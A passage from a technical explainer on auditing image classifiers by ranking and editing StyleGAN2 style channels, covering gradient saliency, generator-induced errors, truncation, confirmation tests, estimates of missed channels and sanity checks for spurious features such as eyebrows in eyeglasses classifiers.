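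*RelP* (2025) replaces the ordinary slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output's score back through a network using special rules. The paper reports that this agrees more closely with activation patching than attribution patching does, and takes a similar amount of computation. Using it on channels would require choosing suitable rules for StyleGAN2's weight rescaling.

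### Why the agreement may not carry over to StyleGAN2

Attribution patching failed on a different kind of network in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applied it to π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The estimated and measured effects had no significant correlation (0.089 for the values and 0.097 for the ranks). For one type of instruction change, which involved directions, the gradient estimate was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative. The comparison covered the effects of whole layers, and Kramár and colleagues had expected estimates to be less reliable for units that large.

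A channel is a small unit, but several properties of StyleGAN2 could still make its slope a poor estimate of its effect. A changed feature map passes through the generator's later layers, each with its own nonlinear steps, and then through the whole classifier. In a language model, by contrast, much of the path from a unit to the answer consists of additions to the residual stream, which are linear.

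The edits are also larger relative to the network's usual activations. Attribution patching usually swaps in an activation from another prompt, whereas Detect moves every channel by the same visible step, however narrow that channel's usual range. Because of curvature, doubling the step doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the leading part of the error.

The pruning correlations also come from averages over many images, up to a few thousand in the 2019 study. Averaging can partly cancel errors that differ from image to image, but a ranking for one face doesn't benefit from this.

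Chen and colleagues edited only the channels that each method had selected, so their experiment shows that gradient saliency found some influential channels, but not how many it missed.

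## Errors that come from the generator

Editing the image and measuring the logit again corrects a misleading slope but not faults in the edited image, because the slope and the measured effect both depend on what the generator draws.

### Powerful channels and sensitive classifiers

By the chain rule, a channel's slope is the dot product of the pixel gradient and the channel's effect on the picture, so it splits into three factors:

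$$\frac{\partial F_t(G(s))}{\partial s_c} = \lVert \nabla_x F_t \rVert \cdot \left\lVert \frac{\partial x}{\partial s_c} \right\rVert \cdot \cos\theta_c$$

The first factor is the length of the pixel gradient, which is the same for every channel on a given image. The second is how much the channel changes the image, which depends only on the generator. The angle $\theta_c$ is between the change the channel makes and the change that would raise the logit fastest.

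A channel can rank high because it changes the picture a lot. Suppose the pixel gradient has length 1. A lighting channel changes the picture by 40 per unit, and that change has a cosine of 0.01 with the gradient. An eyebrow channel changes the picture by 2 per unit, with a cosine of 0.1. Multiplying these numbers gives slopes of 0.4 and 0.2, so the lighting channel ranks first. But for the same amount of image change, the classifier responds ten times as strongly to the eyebrows. Many other classifiers on this generator would probably also give the lighting channel a high score.

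Dividing each slope by $\lVert \partial x/\partial s_c \rVert$ removes the generator's factor and, like scaling by the standard deviation, the arbitrary units of the channels. To estimate all 9,088 norms, a user can give every pixel value a random weight from a standard normal distribution, add up the weighted pixels and backpropagate from the sum. Over repeated draws of the weights, the square of each channel's derivative averages to $\lVert \partial x/\partial s_c \rVert^2$. Fifty passes give each norm to within about 10% and take at most two seconds per face at the speed estimated earlier. The norms can then be reused for every classifier tested on that face.

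Dividing the change in the classifier's output by the change in pixels can distort the ranking. Removing a pair of glasses changes many pixels, so the division lowers the score of the edit that matters most to an eyeglasses classifier. A channel that barely changes the picture can get an enormous ratio from rounding error alone. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people see, since shifting a lock of hair slightly may change more pixels than removing a thin frame. And the ratio favours faint changes that fool the classifier without altering anything meaningful.

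*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses a related ratio to judge finished edits. It divides the rise in the target's logit by the change in the classifier's internal features, and adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the ratio from becoming extremely large.

For screening, it seems best to choose channels by the undivided score and then use the ratio to interpret them. Another option is to compare two classifiers on the same face. Dividing one classifier's slope for a channel by the other's cancels the generator's factor, so if a channel ranks high for only one classifier, that suggests its rank comes from the classifier rather than the generator.

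### Properties that the generator cannot draw

If a generator never draws hats, a classifier could rely heavily on hats without this showing up in any channel's score. The ranking would still look complete, because every channel gets a score.

Generators are especially likely to leave out small details that matter to a specialized classifier. StylEx deals with this by training the generator together with the classifier it is meant to explain. For each training photograph $x$, the procedure in *Explaining in Style* is:

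1. An encoder network converts the photograph into *w*.
2. The system appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to *w*, computes the styles from both, and generates a picture $x'$.
3. A reconstruction loss penalizes differences between $x'$ and $x$. It compares their pixels, their encodings, and their features in another network, using a perceptual distance called LPIPS.
4. A classifier loss penalizes differences between $C(x')$ and $C(x)$.
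5. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from photographs, penalizes unrealistic results.

The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + D_{KL}\left[C(x')\,\Vert\,C(x)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ comes from the discriminator, $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is StyleGAN2's usual regularization, and the last term is the classifier loss. If a generator smooths away a lesion that the classifier relies on, $C(x')$ moves away from $C(x)$ and the loss rises.

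To test the effect of training the generator with the classifier, the StylEx team took 1,000 random images and counted how many changed class after edits to at most ten channels. They compared three systems. The first selected channels with the example-based method of Wu and colleagues on an ordinary StyleGAN2. The second ran StylEx's own search, AttFind, on a generator trained without the classifier. The third was the full StylEx system.

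| Classifier | Example-based selection | AttFind, ordinary training | AttFind, trained with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

On faces, nearly all the improvement comes from the search, and training with the classifier adds less than one percentage point. On retinas, the search alone achieves 0%, because the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking retinas and no edit could make the disease appear. This 0% is due to the generator and doesn't show that the classifier ignores everything in the image.

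But a high flip rate doesn't prove that the generator covers everything. Ten edits to skin, eyebrows and glasses may flip nearly every face even if the classifier also responds to something the generator leaves out. The figure for cats and dogs is low because the two classes differ in many ways, so it takes more edits to flip an image. With 40 channels, the full system flipped 94% of the images.

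The classifier loss can also introduce errors, because it is low for any picture that gets the right output from the classifier, even if the relevant detail isn't visible. A generator could reduce this loss partly by adding faint textures that only this classifier responds to. The leading retina channels did match known signs of disease, which is reassuring, but the user studies didn't include retinas, only faces, leaves, cats and dogs.

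The replication by van de Geijn and colleagues could not determine how much the classifier's involvement matters. The original team had released only one trained model and no training code, and told the replicators that training StylEx took about a week on eight graphics cards. The replicators therefore rebuilt the training procedure and tried it on small pictures of handwritten 8s and 9s. The reconstruction error often stopped falling for long stretches, and some runs never recovered within 50,000 steps. Only one of their two training schemes converged. Their successful example used a faulty classifier that always output "8", so the generator in effect trained without a classifier.

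Van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022) trained new models on three datasets for a second replication, also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*. Their results support the original claims that people can recognize the attributes and that editing them flips decisions. But they used much smaller images of poorer quality, and they warn against comparing their numbers directly with the original ones.

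An auditor with an ordinary StyleGAN2 can at least check for the failure seen with the retinas by comparing the classifier's logits on real and generated pictures. Running the classifier on 10,000 generated pictures takes about two and a half minutes at the speed given earlier. If real photographs produce logits from −8 to 8 and generated ones only from −8 to −3, the generator is missing something the classifier uses. Similar ranges are less conclusive, because a generator can reach the same logits while leaving out one of several properties that affect them.

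### Unnatural combinations of styles

Stacking the matrices that turn *w* into each layer's styles gives $s = Aw + b$, where $A$ has 9,088 rows and 512 columns. Changing *w* can therefore move the style vector in at most 512 independent directions, and it can rarely change one channel without changing others.

To see how far such an edit departs from the usual combinations, let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that *w* can produce. The part of a unit step in channel $c$ that lies along them has squared length $\lVert P e_c \rVert^2$. If $A$ has full rank, the average over all the channels is

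$$\frac{1}{9{,}088}\sum_c \lVert P e_c \rVert^2 = \frac{512}{9{,}088} \approx 0.056$$

So on average about 94% of a one-channel edit, measured by squared length, points in a direction that no change of *w* produces.

The images usually look better than the geometry suggests. A coarse layer has 512 styles, so some *w* can probably produce almost any combination of them if the other layers are ignored. StyleGAN2's training also sometimes feeds different *w* vectors to different layers, so the later layers are trained on some mismatched inputs. But the *w* that fits the edited layer may be far from anything the mapping network outputs, and larger edits make this more likely.

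Detect's common step of 10 can be extreme for a channel with a narrow range and can leave blotches, smeared skin or bent outlines. If the logit then falls, the classifier may be responding to these artifacts rather than to the attribute the channel normally controls. Edits at one, two and three standard deviations make this easier to judge. A logit that falls steadily as the eyebrows rise is better evidence that the classifier responds to eyebrows than one that drops only when the forehead becomes distorted.

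Combining several edits makes the problem worse. Van der Vleuten and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The FID rose with the number of attributes they edited, so declining image quality may partly explain some of the flips in a ten-channel test.

It is possible to make a more natural edit by changing *w* instead. If $a_c$ is the row of $A$ for channel $c$, the smallest change in *w* that moves the channel by $\delta$ is $\delta a_c / \lVert a_c \rVert^2$. Every other channel $j$ then moves by

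$$\delta\,\frac{a_j \cdot a_c}{\lVert a_c \rVert^2}$$

A natural edit keeps the styles compatible with each other, but it changes other channels too. If editing the channel alone lowers the logit and the natural edit doesn't, the effect may depend on an unusual combination of styles, or the other channels may have cancelled it. Comparing the two images will often show which.

### Truncation

Truncation moves a generated face towards the average one:

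$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\psi = 0$ every face is the average face. Styles are linear in *w* plus a constant, so each style moves towards its own average by the same proportion.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects test images. They blended the latent code of one class with that of a rival until the classifier's answer changed, and collected 25 such images at each setting. Two people judged whether each image still showed its original class. The judges accepted 44% of the handwritten digits without truncation, 80% at $\psi = 0.6$ and 68% at $\psi = 0.5$. For small colour photographs, acceptance rose from 52% without truncation to 68% at $\psi = 0.6$. The accepted digits also became more alike, as their average LPIPS distance fell from 0.194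 without truncation to 0.152 at $\psi = 0.6$.

With 25 images per setting, each percentage has a standard error of up to ten points. The rise from 44% to 80% is probably real, but the difference between 80% and 68% could easily be due to chance. The pictures were at most 32 pixels wide, so the best value of $\psi$ for large faces may differ.

Truncation alone can change the classifier's answer. Merabishvili and colleagues lowered only $\psi$, step by step, on pictures of clothing. From 93 starting images, they obtained 25 that people still accepted as the original class but the classifier labelled differently. It is therefore best to truncate first, read the logit again, and keep the same $\psi$ for the ranking and the tests.

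Truncation improves the starting face for screening, but a step of 10 in one channel still takes the styles just as far from their usual combinations. Strong truncation also removes the unusual faces where an auditor might find the most interesting failures. A sensible plan is to rank channels on mildly truncated faces, then repeat the ranking on some untruncated faces that look normal.

### Channels that change several things

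Disentanglement scores already suggest that many channels affect more than one attribute, which makes their measured effects harder to interpret.

The StylEx team tested whether people see a single, consistent change. Participants watched two animations of one channel's effect, then tried to pick out another animation of the same channel. For the top six channels of each classifier, they were right 92 to 98% of the time with StylEx and 65 to 91% with the example-based method. Van de Geijn and colleagues repeated the test with 30 people and found similar accuracy on faces (94 and 98%).

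They also asked people to describe each change in a few words. For one face channel, 90% of the descriptions included "glass". For a channel that the researchers labelled as skin colour, 37% included "bright", 30% "skin" and 27% "light". An auditor who found this channel near the top of a ranking couldn't tell whether the classifier is sensitive to skin tone or to lighting, and the two would call for very different responses.

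Even complete agreement among viewers isn't proof of a clean channel. People name the change they notice most, while the classifier may respond to a fainter one that comes with it. One way to separate them is to paste part of the edited picture into the original. With a mask $m$ that equals 1 over the glasses and 0 elsewhere, the mixed picture is

$$x_{mix} = m \odot x_{edited} + (1 - m) \odot x_{original}$$

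If the logit falls as far on the mixed picture as on the fully edited one, the change around the glasses is probably enough to explain the effect. The test can't separate skin tone from lighting, since both affect the same pixels. A visible seam can also affect the classifier's output.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) applies a similar mask while generating an image. It searches for a small, realistic change that flips a classifier's answer, and it restores regions that have barely changed. It gets a second explanation of the same answer by blocking the regions that the first one altered.

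In one of Zeid and Bender's examples, editing large face pictures for a blond-hair classifier also changed the eye colour. They take this as a sign that the method found a confounder, since blue eyes and blond hair often occur together. But a generator that has learned the same association might change the eyes even if the classifier ignores them. Changing only the eye colour and reading the logit would show whether the classifier responds to it.

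### Starting from a real photograph

To screen a real photograph, the user must first find channel values that reproduce it, and the reconstruction is never exact. If it smooths out a scar or a thin metal frame, the ranking applies to a face without that detail.

Reconstruction error is easy to overlook when the reconstruction looks like the photograph. Suppose the classifier gives the photograph a logit of 6 and the reconstruction a logit of 3.5. An edit that lowers the reconstruction's logit to 2.5 has an effect of 1. Comparing the edited picture with the photograph would give an effect of 3.5, of which 2.5 is reconstruction error. The user should measure each effect from the reconstruction, and should doubt the ranking if the photograph and the reconstruction differ in logit by more than the effects being ranked.

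StylEx's classifier loss pushes the two logits together but doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction. When van de Geijn and colleagues reconstructed face photographs with the original StylEx model, the results were blurred. They got clearer results after converting the network to another software framework with the same trained weights, which they attribute to differences between the two frameworks.

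An optimizer can reach a closer fit by adjusting every style separately instead of going through *w*. But the resulting combination of styles may be strange, and later edits could then behave badly. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* instead trains an encoder, then briefly fine-tunes it together with the generator.

Another option is to add only the difference that an edit makes to the original photograph:

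$$x_{new} = x + G(s + \delta e_c) - G(s)$$

The difference between a photograph and its reconstruction can be added back to each edited image. Before any edit, the result is exactly the photograph, so the starting logit is correct. This correction works best for small changes in colour or texture. If an edit moves a jaw or a glasses frame, the old outline remains as a ghost wherever the reconstruction didn't line up with the photograph. Screening generated faces avoids all of these problems, but the results then describe how the classifier behaves on faces that aren't photographs.

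### Changes that fool the classifier

A classifier's output can change after tiny alterations to an image that no person would consider relevant, known as adversarial changes. A generator rules out many of these because it can't produce arbitrary pixel patterns, but a flexible generator can still produce realistic pictures that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

Methods that move many channels at once are much more prone to errors from the generator than one-channel edits. If all 9,088 slopes had a size of 0.05, then to a first approximation, moving every channel by 0.01 in its helpful direction would change the logit by about 4.5, while moving one channel by 0.01 would change it by 0.0005. The evidence below comes from methods that change a whole latent code, so the danger is probably smaller for one-channel edits.

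Zeid and Bender study how the source of the gradient affects the problem. They search the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3, a large image generator, and normally take gradients from a distilled classifier instead of the original. The distilled classifier is a second network trained to imitate the original's outputs. Its activation functions and training are chosen to make its gradients change gradually, and part of the training uses images altered to fool it.

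They call a flip non-adversarial if a smoothed classifier changes its answer along with the original. The table gives the results for a blond-hair classifier. The last column is the share of all test images on which the smoothed classifier changed its answer.

| Source of the gradient | Non-adversarial share of flips | Smoothed classifier flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 44.4% | 28% |
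| SmoothDiff | 52.2% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients | 55.4% | 36% |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 56% |
| Distilled classifier | 86.7% | 72% |

These percentages exactly match a test on 100 images in which 28 of 63 flips were non-adversarial for the original gradient, 56 of 70 for SmoothGrad and 72 of 83 for the distilled classifier. If that was the test, SmoothGrad's advantage over the original gradient is about 4.5 standard errors. The distilled classifier's lead over SmoothGrad in the first column is about 1.1 standard errors, which could be chance.

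The judge, a smoothed classifier, is also biased towards the distilled classifier that supplied the gradients, because Zeid and Bender trained the two in similar ways. SmoothGrad had no such direct advantage, so its result is more persuasive. That result supports using SmoothGrad for channels too, although it came from a different generator and a different kind of edit.

An earlier system from the same line of work, described in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), depended on smoothing even more. Switching off smoothing cut the share of images that changed class to about 2%. Removing the step that keeps images realistic made adversarial flips much more common.

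A distilled classifier's gradients rank the channels that influence the copy, which may lack some of the original's quirks. For example, if the original responds to sunlight only over a narrow range, smooth training could remove that response, and an audit using the copy's ranking would miss a real fault. The user can still take candidate channels from both networks, as long as they test every candidate on the original.

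*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* leaves the classifier's gradient alone and changes how the method measures distance. It works in *z* with StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, and it borrows features from a robust network, one trained to resist adversarial changes. The method starts with a path of latent codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ from the input to a real example of the target class. It then minimizes

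$$E = \frac{1}{2\,\Delta t}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k \left\lVert h_k(G(z_{i+1})) - h_k(G(z_i)) \right\rVert^2$$

where $h_k$ gives the features in layer $k$ of the robust network, $w_k$ is that layer's weight and $\Delta t = 1/T$. Small values mean that the picture changes gradually in ways the robust network registers. In a second stage, the method pulls the endpoint back towards the input while a classification loss keeps it in the target class.

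The table compares this with plain gradient descent on pictures of animals. Robust FID is the FID computed with a robust network. The semantic margin is positive if an edited picture is closer to training images of the target class than to those of other classes.

| Measure | Plain gradient descent | Perceptual geodesics |
|---|---|---|
| Images that changed class | 92% | 95% |
| FID | 23.5 | 8.3 |
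| Robust FID | 46.7 | 9.1 |
| Semantic margin | −0.14 | 0.74 |

The flip rates are nearly equal, so they don't show the difference in quality. With plain gradient descent, the classifier assigned the target class to 92% of the pictures, but an independent robust network still rated them, on average, as more like other classes.

Part of the new method's advantage comes from starting with a real picture of the target class, which makes a realistic endpoint easier to reach, and from optimizing features similar to those used by two of the measures. The method also scores clearly better on ordinary FID, which is less affected by this overlap in features. Each image took 3.4 minutes on a fast graphics card, compared with 1.6 for plain gradient descent, and the method produces an edited picture rather than a ranking of channels.

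Its distance measure could still help with a ranking, because the user can compare the change in the logit after each one-channel edit with the change in a robust network's features. If the logit moves by 3 but those features barely change, the edit may have added a faint texture without changing anything a person would name. That would be a real weakness in the classifier, but it would be wrong to report it as a dependence on eyebrows, even if the channel usually controls them.

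## Confirming a ranking and estimating what it missed

Some of a ranking's predictions about which channels matter will be wrong. Editing the picture and measuring the logit again shows which ones.

1. Choose the step size, the threshold and the number of test faces before looking at any results.
2. Move each selected channel up by the step, generate the picture and record the change in the logit. Restore the original face, then move the channel down.
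3. Look at the edited pictures and set aside any with blotches or bent outlines.
4. Repeat on new faces that played no part in the screening.
5. Keep the channels that pass the threshold on enough of the new faces.

Testing 390 channels in both directions takes 780 runs, or about 12 seconds per face at the speed estimated earlier. Detect uses the sign of each channel's score to choose the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence, and tests only that one. This halves the number of runs but misses the effect if the sign is wrong. It also misses irrelevant changes that make the classifier more confident, such as brighter sunlight that raises its confidence that a person is wearing glasses.

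Confirming a ranking requires new faces because the largest of many measured effects is usually large partly by chance. Suppose that 390 channels each change the logit by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between faces. On a single face, the largest of the 390 changes will typically be about 3.5. That effect is real for that face, but the same channel will average 0.5 on new faces.

A threshold relative to the original logit, like Chen and colleagues' 40%, is easy to pass on faces where the classifier is unsure. At a logit of 0.5 a change of 0.2 is enough, while at a logit of 10 it has to exceed 4. A fixed threshold in logits avoids this problem, and a user who prefers a relative one can also require a minimum change in logits.

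Testing more faces makes it possible to detect rarer effects. Chen and colleagues compared two eyeglasses classifiers on 88 faces and kept only the channels that were influential on more than one face. Even if screening selected a channel on every face, the channel would meet this rule 94% of the time if it passes the threshold on 5% of faces, but only 22% of the time if it passes on 1%. The rule removed 142 of 236 channels for one classifier and 390 of 450 for the other. Some of the removed channels were probably flukes, but others may be real weaknesses that affect few people.

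### How many channels to keep

Detect's quotas are 15 channels in each early or middle layer and 5 in each of the finest layers. They come from counting how many channels in each layer lowered the logit by more than 1.

This choice of quotas is reasonable for finding large effects but less so for finding spurious ones, which were more common in the later layers, because the finest of those layers have the smaller quota. The threshold of 1 used to choose the quotas also differs from the one used later to decide whether a channel is influential. On a face with a logit of 6, an edit that lowers the logit by 1.5 meets the first threshold but not the second.

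A user can check a quota by seeing how often channels pass at each rank. If 9% of the channels ranked 1 to 5 in their layer pass, but only 1% of those ranked 11 to 15 do, a longer list would add little. If 5% of the last group still pass, the cut-off is too early. Testing five more channels in each of StyleGAN2's 26 layers takes about four seconds per face, so there is no strong reason to keep the quota small.

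### Estimating the misses

Testing the listed channels shows nothing about the channels left off, however long the list is. Editing a random sample of the rejected channels in exactly the same way makes it possible to estimate what the ranking missed.

If a share $q$ of the rejected channels would pass the threshold, the chance that none of $n$ randomly drawn ones passes is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $q$ at 95% confidence:

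$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 tested rejected channels passes, up to about 1% of all the rejected channels may still matter, or about 90 out of 9,000. The table gives the limits for some other results.

| Channels sampled | Channels that pass | Best estimate of misses in 9,000 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 300 | 1 | 30 | 140 |
| 300 | 3 | 90 | 230 |
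| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Whether missing 90 channels is a lot depends on how many the screen found. If it confirmed 50, the clean sample of 300 shows only that it found at least 36% of the influential channels (50 of 140). To show that it missed no more than five, the user would have to test about 3,500 of the 9,000 and find no influential ones.

At that point it is simpler to test all 9,088 channels in both directions on a few faces. This takes about four and a half minutes per face on the user's hardware, so testing ten faces takes about 45 minutes and gives an exact count of the misses on those faces. Sampling makes more sense when the classifier is slow or there are many faces.

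The sample has to come from all the rejected channels. Those just below the cut-off are more likely to pass, so applying their pass rate to the rest would overestimate the misses. A user can sample the channels near the cut-off and the rest separately, then scale each result by the size of its group. If 6 of 150 pass among the 1,000 channels just below the cut-off, the estimate for that group is 40 misses, and the obvious response is to lengthen the list. If none of 150 passes among the other 8,000, the upper limit for that group is 160 misses. Splitting the sample weakens this limit because it leaves fewer tests for the larger group.

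If the user tests each sampled channel on one face, a "miss" is a pair of a channel and a face, and the 1% limit applies to those pairs, not to channels. A channel that matters on one face in ten would show an effect in only a tenth of such tests. Because the test edits one channel at a time, it also will not reveal redundant or interacting channels.

### Random channels as a control

If 20% of the channels on the list pass and 15% of randomly chosen channels also pass, the ranking has contributed little. For a fair comparison, the user draws as many random channels from each layer as the screen selected there. Otherwise a ranking could beat chance merely by favouring layers in which every channel has a large effect.

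In the comparison of eyeglasses classifiers, fewer than 2% of Detect's edits passed the 40% threshold, with 548 passing for one classifier and 524 for the other, out of roughly 30,000 each. Chen and colleagues don't report the rate for random channels, so it is unclear how much better than chance the selected channels were.

### Classifiers with randomized weights

Comparing the ranking with random channels tests whether it is better than no ranking, but not whether it depends on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test of this for heatmaps: replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones and compute the heatmap again. If it hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the classifier learned. They randomized the weights all at once, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output down. They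 also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between heatmaps from before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the heatmaps kept their signs, but stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues took absolute values first.

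Channel rankings also use absolute values, so the same thing could happen to them. To run the test, the user keeps the generator, faces and noise the same, randomizes the classifier and ranks the channels again. The two rankings will agree to some extent, because a channel that changes the picture a lot tends to rank high whatever the classifier has learned.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) provides a baseline by comparing two independently randomized copies of the same network. The copies scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on a measure where 1 means that two networks have nothing in common, so a trained network can't be expected to differ from a random one by more than that.

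Suppose two randomized classifiers share 160 of their top 390 channels, and the trained classifier shares 150 with each of them. Two lists chosen at random would share about 17. The trained classifier's list then overlaps the randomized classifiers' lists no more than those overlap each other, and the agreement probably comes from the generator. If the trained classifier instead shared 350 with each, the ranking would describe the generator and be almost useless for testing this classifier.

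The comparison should use ranks rather than measured effects, because a randomized classifier's logits may be close to zero, in which case almost any edit would pass a threshold of 40%.

A heatmap can pass this test without being informative. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that heatmaps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because two separate draws of noise are unrelated. A random ranking of channels would also pass easily. The paper also showed that a good heatmap should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomized, because an input that the lower layers ignore still has no effect on the output. In its experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomization test but better on a test that hid parts of the picture and recorded the classifier's response.

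The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a saliency map may reasonably highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the right answer depended on one of two objects in the picture, and guided backpropagation also passed on those. Similarly, dark eyeglass frames on a pale face may change even an untrained network's output, so a glasses channel that ranks high for both classifiers is not a sign of a bad ranking.

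The current view is that failing the test can rule out a method, but passing it isn't enough reason to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the test necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections to it and treats it as one diagnostic among others. In that paper, randomizing the last three layers of the classifier left SplitLRP's heatmaps nearly identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.

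This control is less important than the random-channel control for someone who goes on to edit the channels, because a ranking that ignored the classifier would also tend to do badly when tested on that classifier. This control is most useful when the ranking is the final result and nobody plans to check it by editing.

### From influential to spurious

Confirmed channels influence the classifier, but someone still has to decide which of them should. Chen and colleagues had hundreds of edited pictures per classifier, so they gave this job to a vision-language model. The model receives the original face, the edited face and a mask of where they differ, and answers whether the edit added or removed eyeglasses. They describe labelling each channel by majority vote over several faces.

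The question allows only two answers, and an edit counts as spurious unless it changes whether glasses are present. An edit that makes the frames thicker is therefore spurious. So is one that merely damages the picture, though such an edit reveals little about the classifier's habits. Conversely, Detect treats an edit as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses and slightly changes something else, even if the classifier responded to the second change.

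To see whether the model's answers match people's, Chen and colleagues put 1,069 questions to 69 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and discarded 22 submissions that failed attention checks. The questions covered relevance and the simpler task of labelling whether a face has glasses. Models agreed with people less often on relevance than on glasses. Chen and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model that was among the best on relevance. They show the agreement rates only in a chart.

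The judge's errors would not necessarily favour either classifier. If the judge is right 90% of the time about both relevant and irrelevant edits, a true relevant share $p$ appears as $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$. This pulls every share towards one half, so two classifiers look more alike than they are. The comparison becomes unfair only if the judge makes more mistakes about one classifier's edits, for instance because changes in lighting are harder to judge than changes in frames.

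### Two eyeglasses classifiers

Chen and colleagues used two classifiers, ResNet50 and SWAG ViT. They trained all of ResNet50 on photographs of celebrities. For SWAG ViT, they trained only a small final part on top of a large pretrained network. Other researchers had reported that SWAG ViT was robust to spurious features, but the published share of relevant channels among its influential ones was only 0.41, compared with 0.65 for ResNet50.

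The counts behind these shares don't add up. If each channel had a single label, as majority voting implies, the relevant and spurious counts would sum to the number of selected channels. ResNet50 has 94 selected channels, but 68 relevant and 36 spurious ones make 104. SWAG ViT has 60 selected channels, but 39 relevant and 56 spurious ones make 95.

The most likely reason is that the table counts a channel under both headings if the judge found it relevant on one face and spurious on another. This would apply to 10 of ResNet50's channels and 35 of SWAG ViT's. The verdicts could differ because the same step might remove thin frames from one face and only fade thick ones on another. The counts of edited pictures do add up, which also suggests that the table includes the judge's verdicts on individual pictures without a vote.

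Under this explanation, a majority vote would have labelled at most 16 of SWAG ViT's 60 selected channels relevant. Of these channels, 4 would have only relevant verdicts, 21 only spurious ones and 35 both. There are 55 relevant verdicts in all. The 4 purely relevant channels use at least 8 of them, because every selected channel was influential on more than one face. The 35 mixed channels use at least one each, which leaves at most 12. A mixed channel needs at least two relevant verdicts to win a majority, so at most 12 mixed channels could do so. Adding the 4 purely relevant channels gives 16.

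| Relevant share | ResNet50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Of edited pictures | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Of channels, by majority vote | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

The last row counts a tie as not relevant. ResNet50 does better on every measure, so the ranking of the two classifiers seems reliable, but the published figures probably understate the gap.

The table also leaves too few edited pictures for the channels that were influential on only one face. It leaves 133 pictures for 142 such channels in ResNet50, and 356 pictures for 390 in SWAG ViT. Each of these channels should have at least one picture, so the totals must follow some other rule, which Chen and colleagues don't explain.

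It is also surprising that 68 channels are relevant, given that Wu and colleagues found four that control eyeglasses. They wanted clean controls, whereas Detect accepts any channel whose edit adds or removes glasses, even if the edit has minor side effects. A step of 10 may also be large enough to change the glasses through channels that normally control something else.

### Retraining the classifier

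Chen and colleagues then used the edited pictures to improve ResNet50. They retrained only its last layer, on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated pictures with corrected labels. Accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100% on generated pictures held out from training, and stayed at 99.7% on ordinary photographs.

This shows that the classifier can learn to handle such pictures without getting worse at its normal task, but it may still rely on eyebrows. The test pictures came from the same generator and the same judge as the training pictures, and Chen and colleagues held them back at random, so edits of the same face or channel could be in both sets. They don't report screening the retrained classifier again. A direct test would be to take new faces, edit the channels that were spurious before retraining, and see whether the logit still moves. Screening from scratch would also show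 whether new spurious channels had replaced the old ones.

### Starting from words

Channel screening finds an influence before anyone names it. ZOOM, the system introduced in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, has the user name attributes first, such as "bushy eyebrows" or "lipstick", and then measures how sensitive the classifier is to each.

ZOOM uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. For each attribute, ZOOM subtracts CLIP's representation of a neutral phrase such as "a face" from that of the same phrase with the attribute added. It then finds the StyleSpace channels that shift CLIP's representation of the picture in the direction of that difference, drops the weak ones and combines the rest into a single direction for the attribute. It uses the classifier's gradient to find how far to move along this combined direction to come closest to flipping the classifier's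 answer. Two penalties keep the picture's structure intact and stop the edit from adding or removing the glasses themselves. The attribute's score is the average change in the classifier's probability over many faces.

Bushy eyebrows scored highest on an eyeglasses classifier, a ResNet50. Chen and colleagues tested a classifier trained on the same celebrity photographs and also found eyebrows among its main spurious features. Two different methods thus point to the same weakness, though both edit faces with StyleGAN2 and could share its faults.

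The ZOOM team also tested the scores on a classifier with a known fault. They trained it to predict perceived age from photographs in which nearly all the young people had a fringe and nearly all the others did not, and ZOOM correctly gave the fringe the highest score. A planted fault is a good control for channel screening too, because it tests whether a ranking finds something that is really there, whereas random channels and random weights can show only that the ranking responds to too much.

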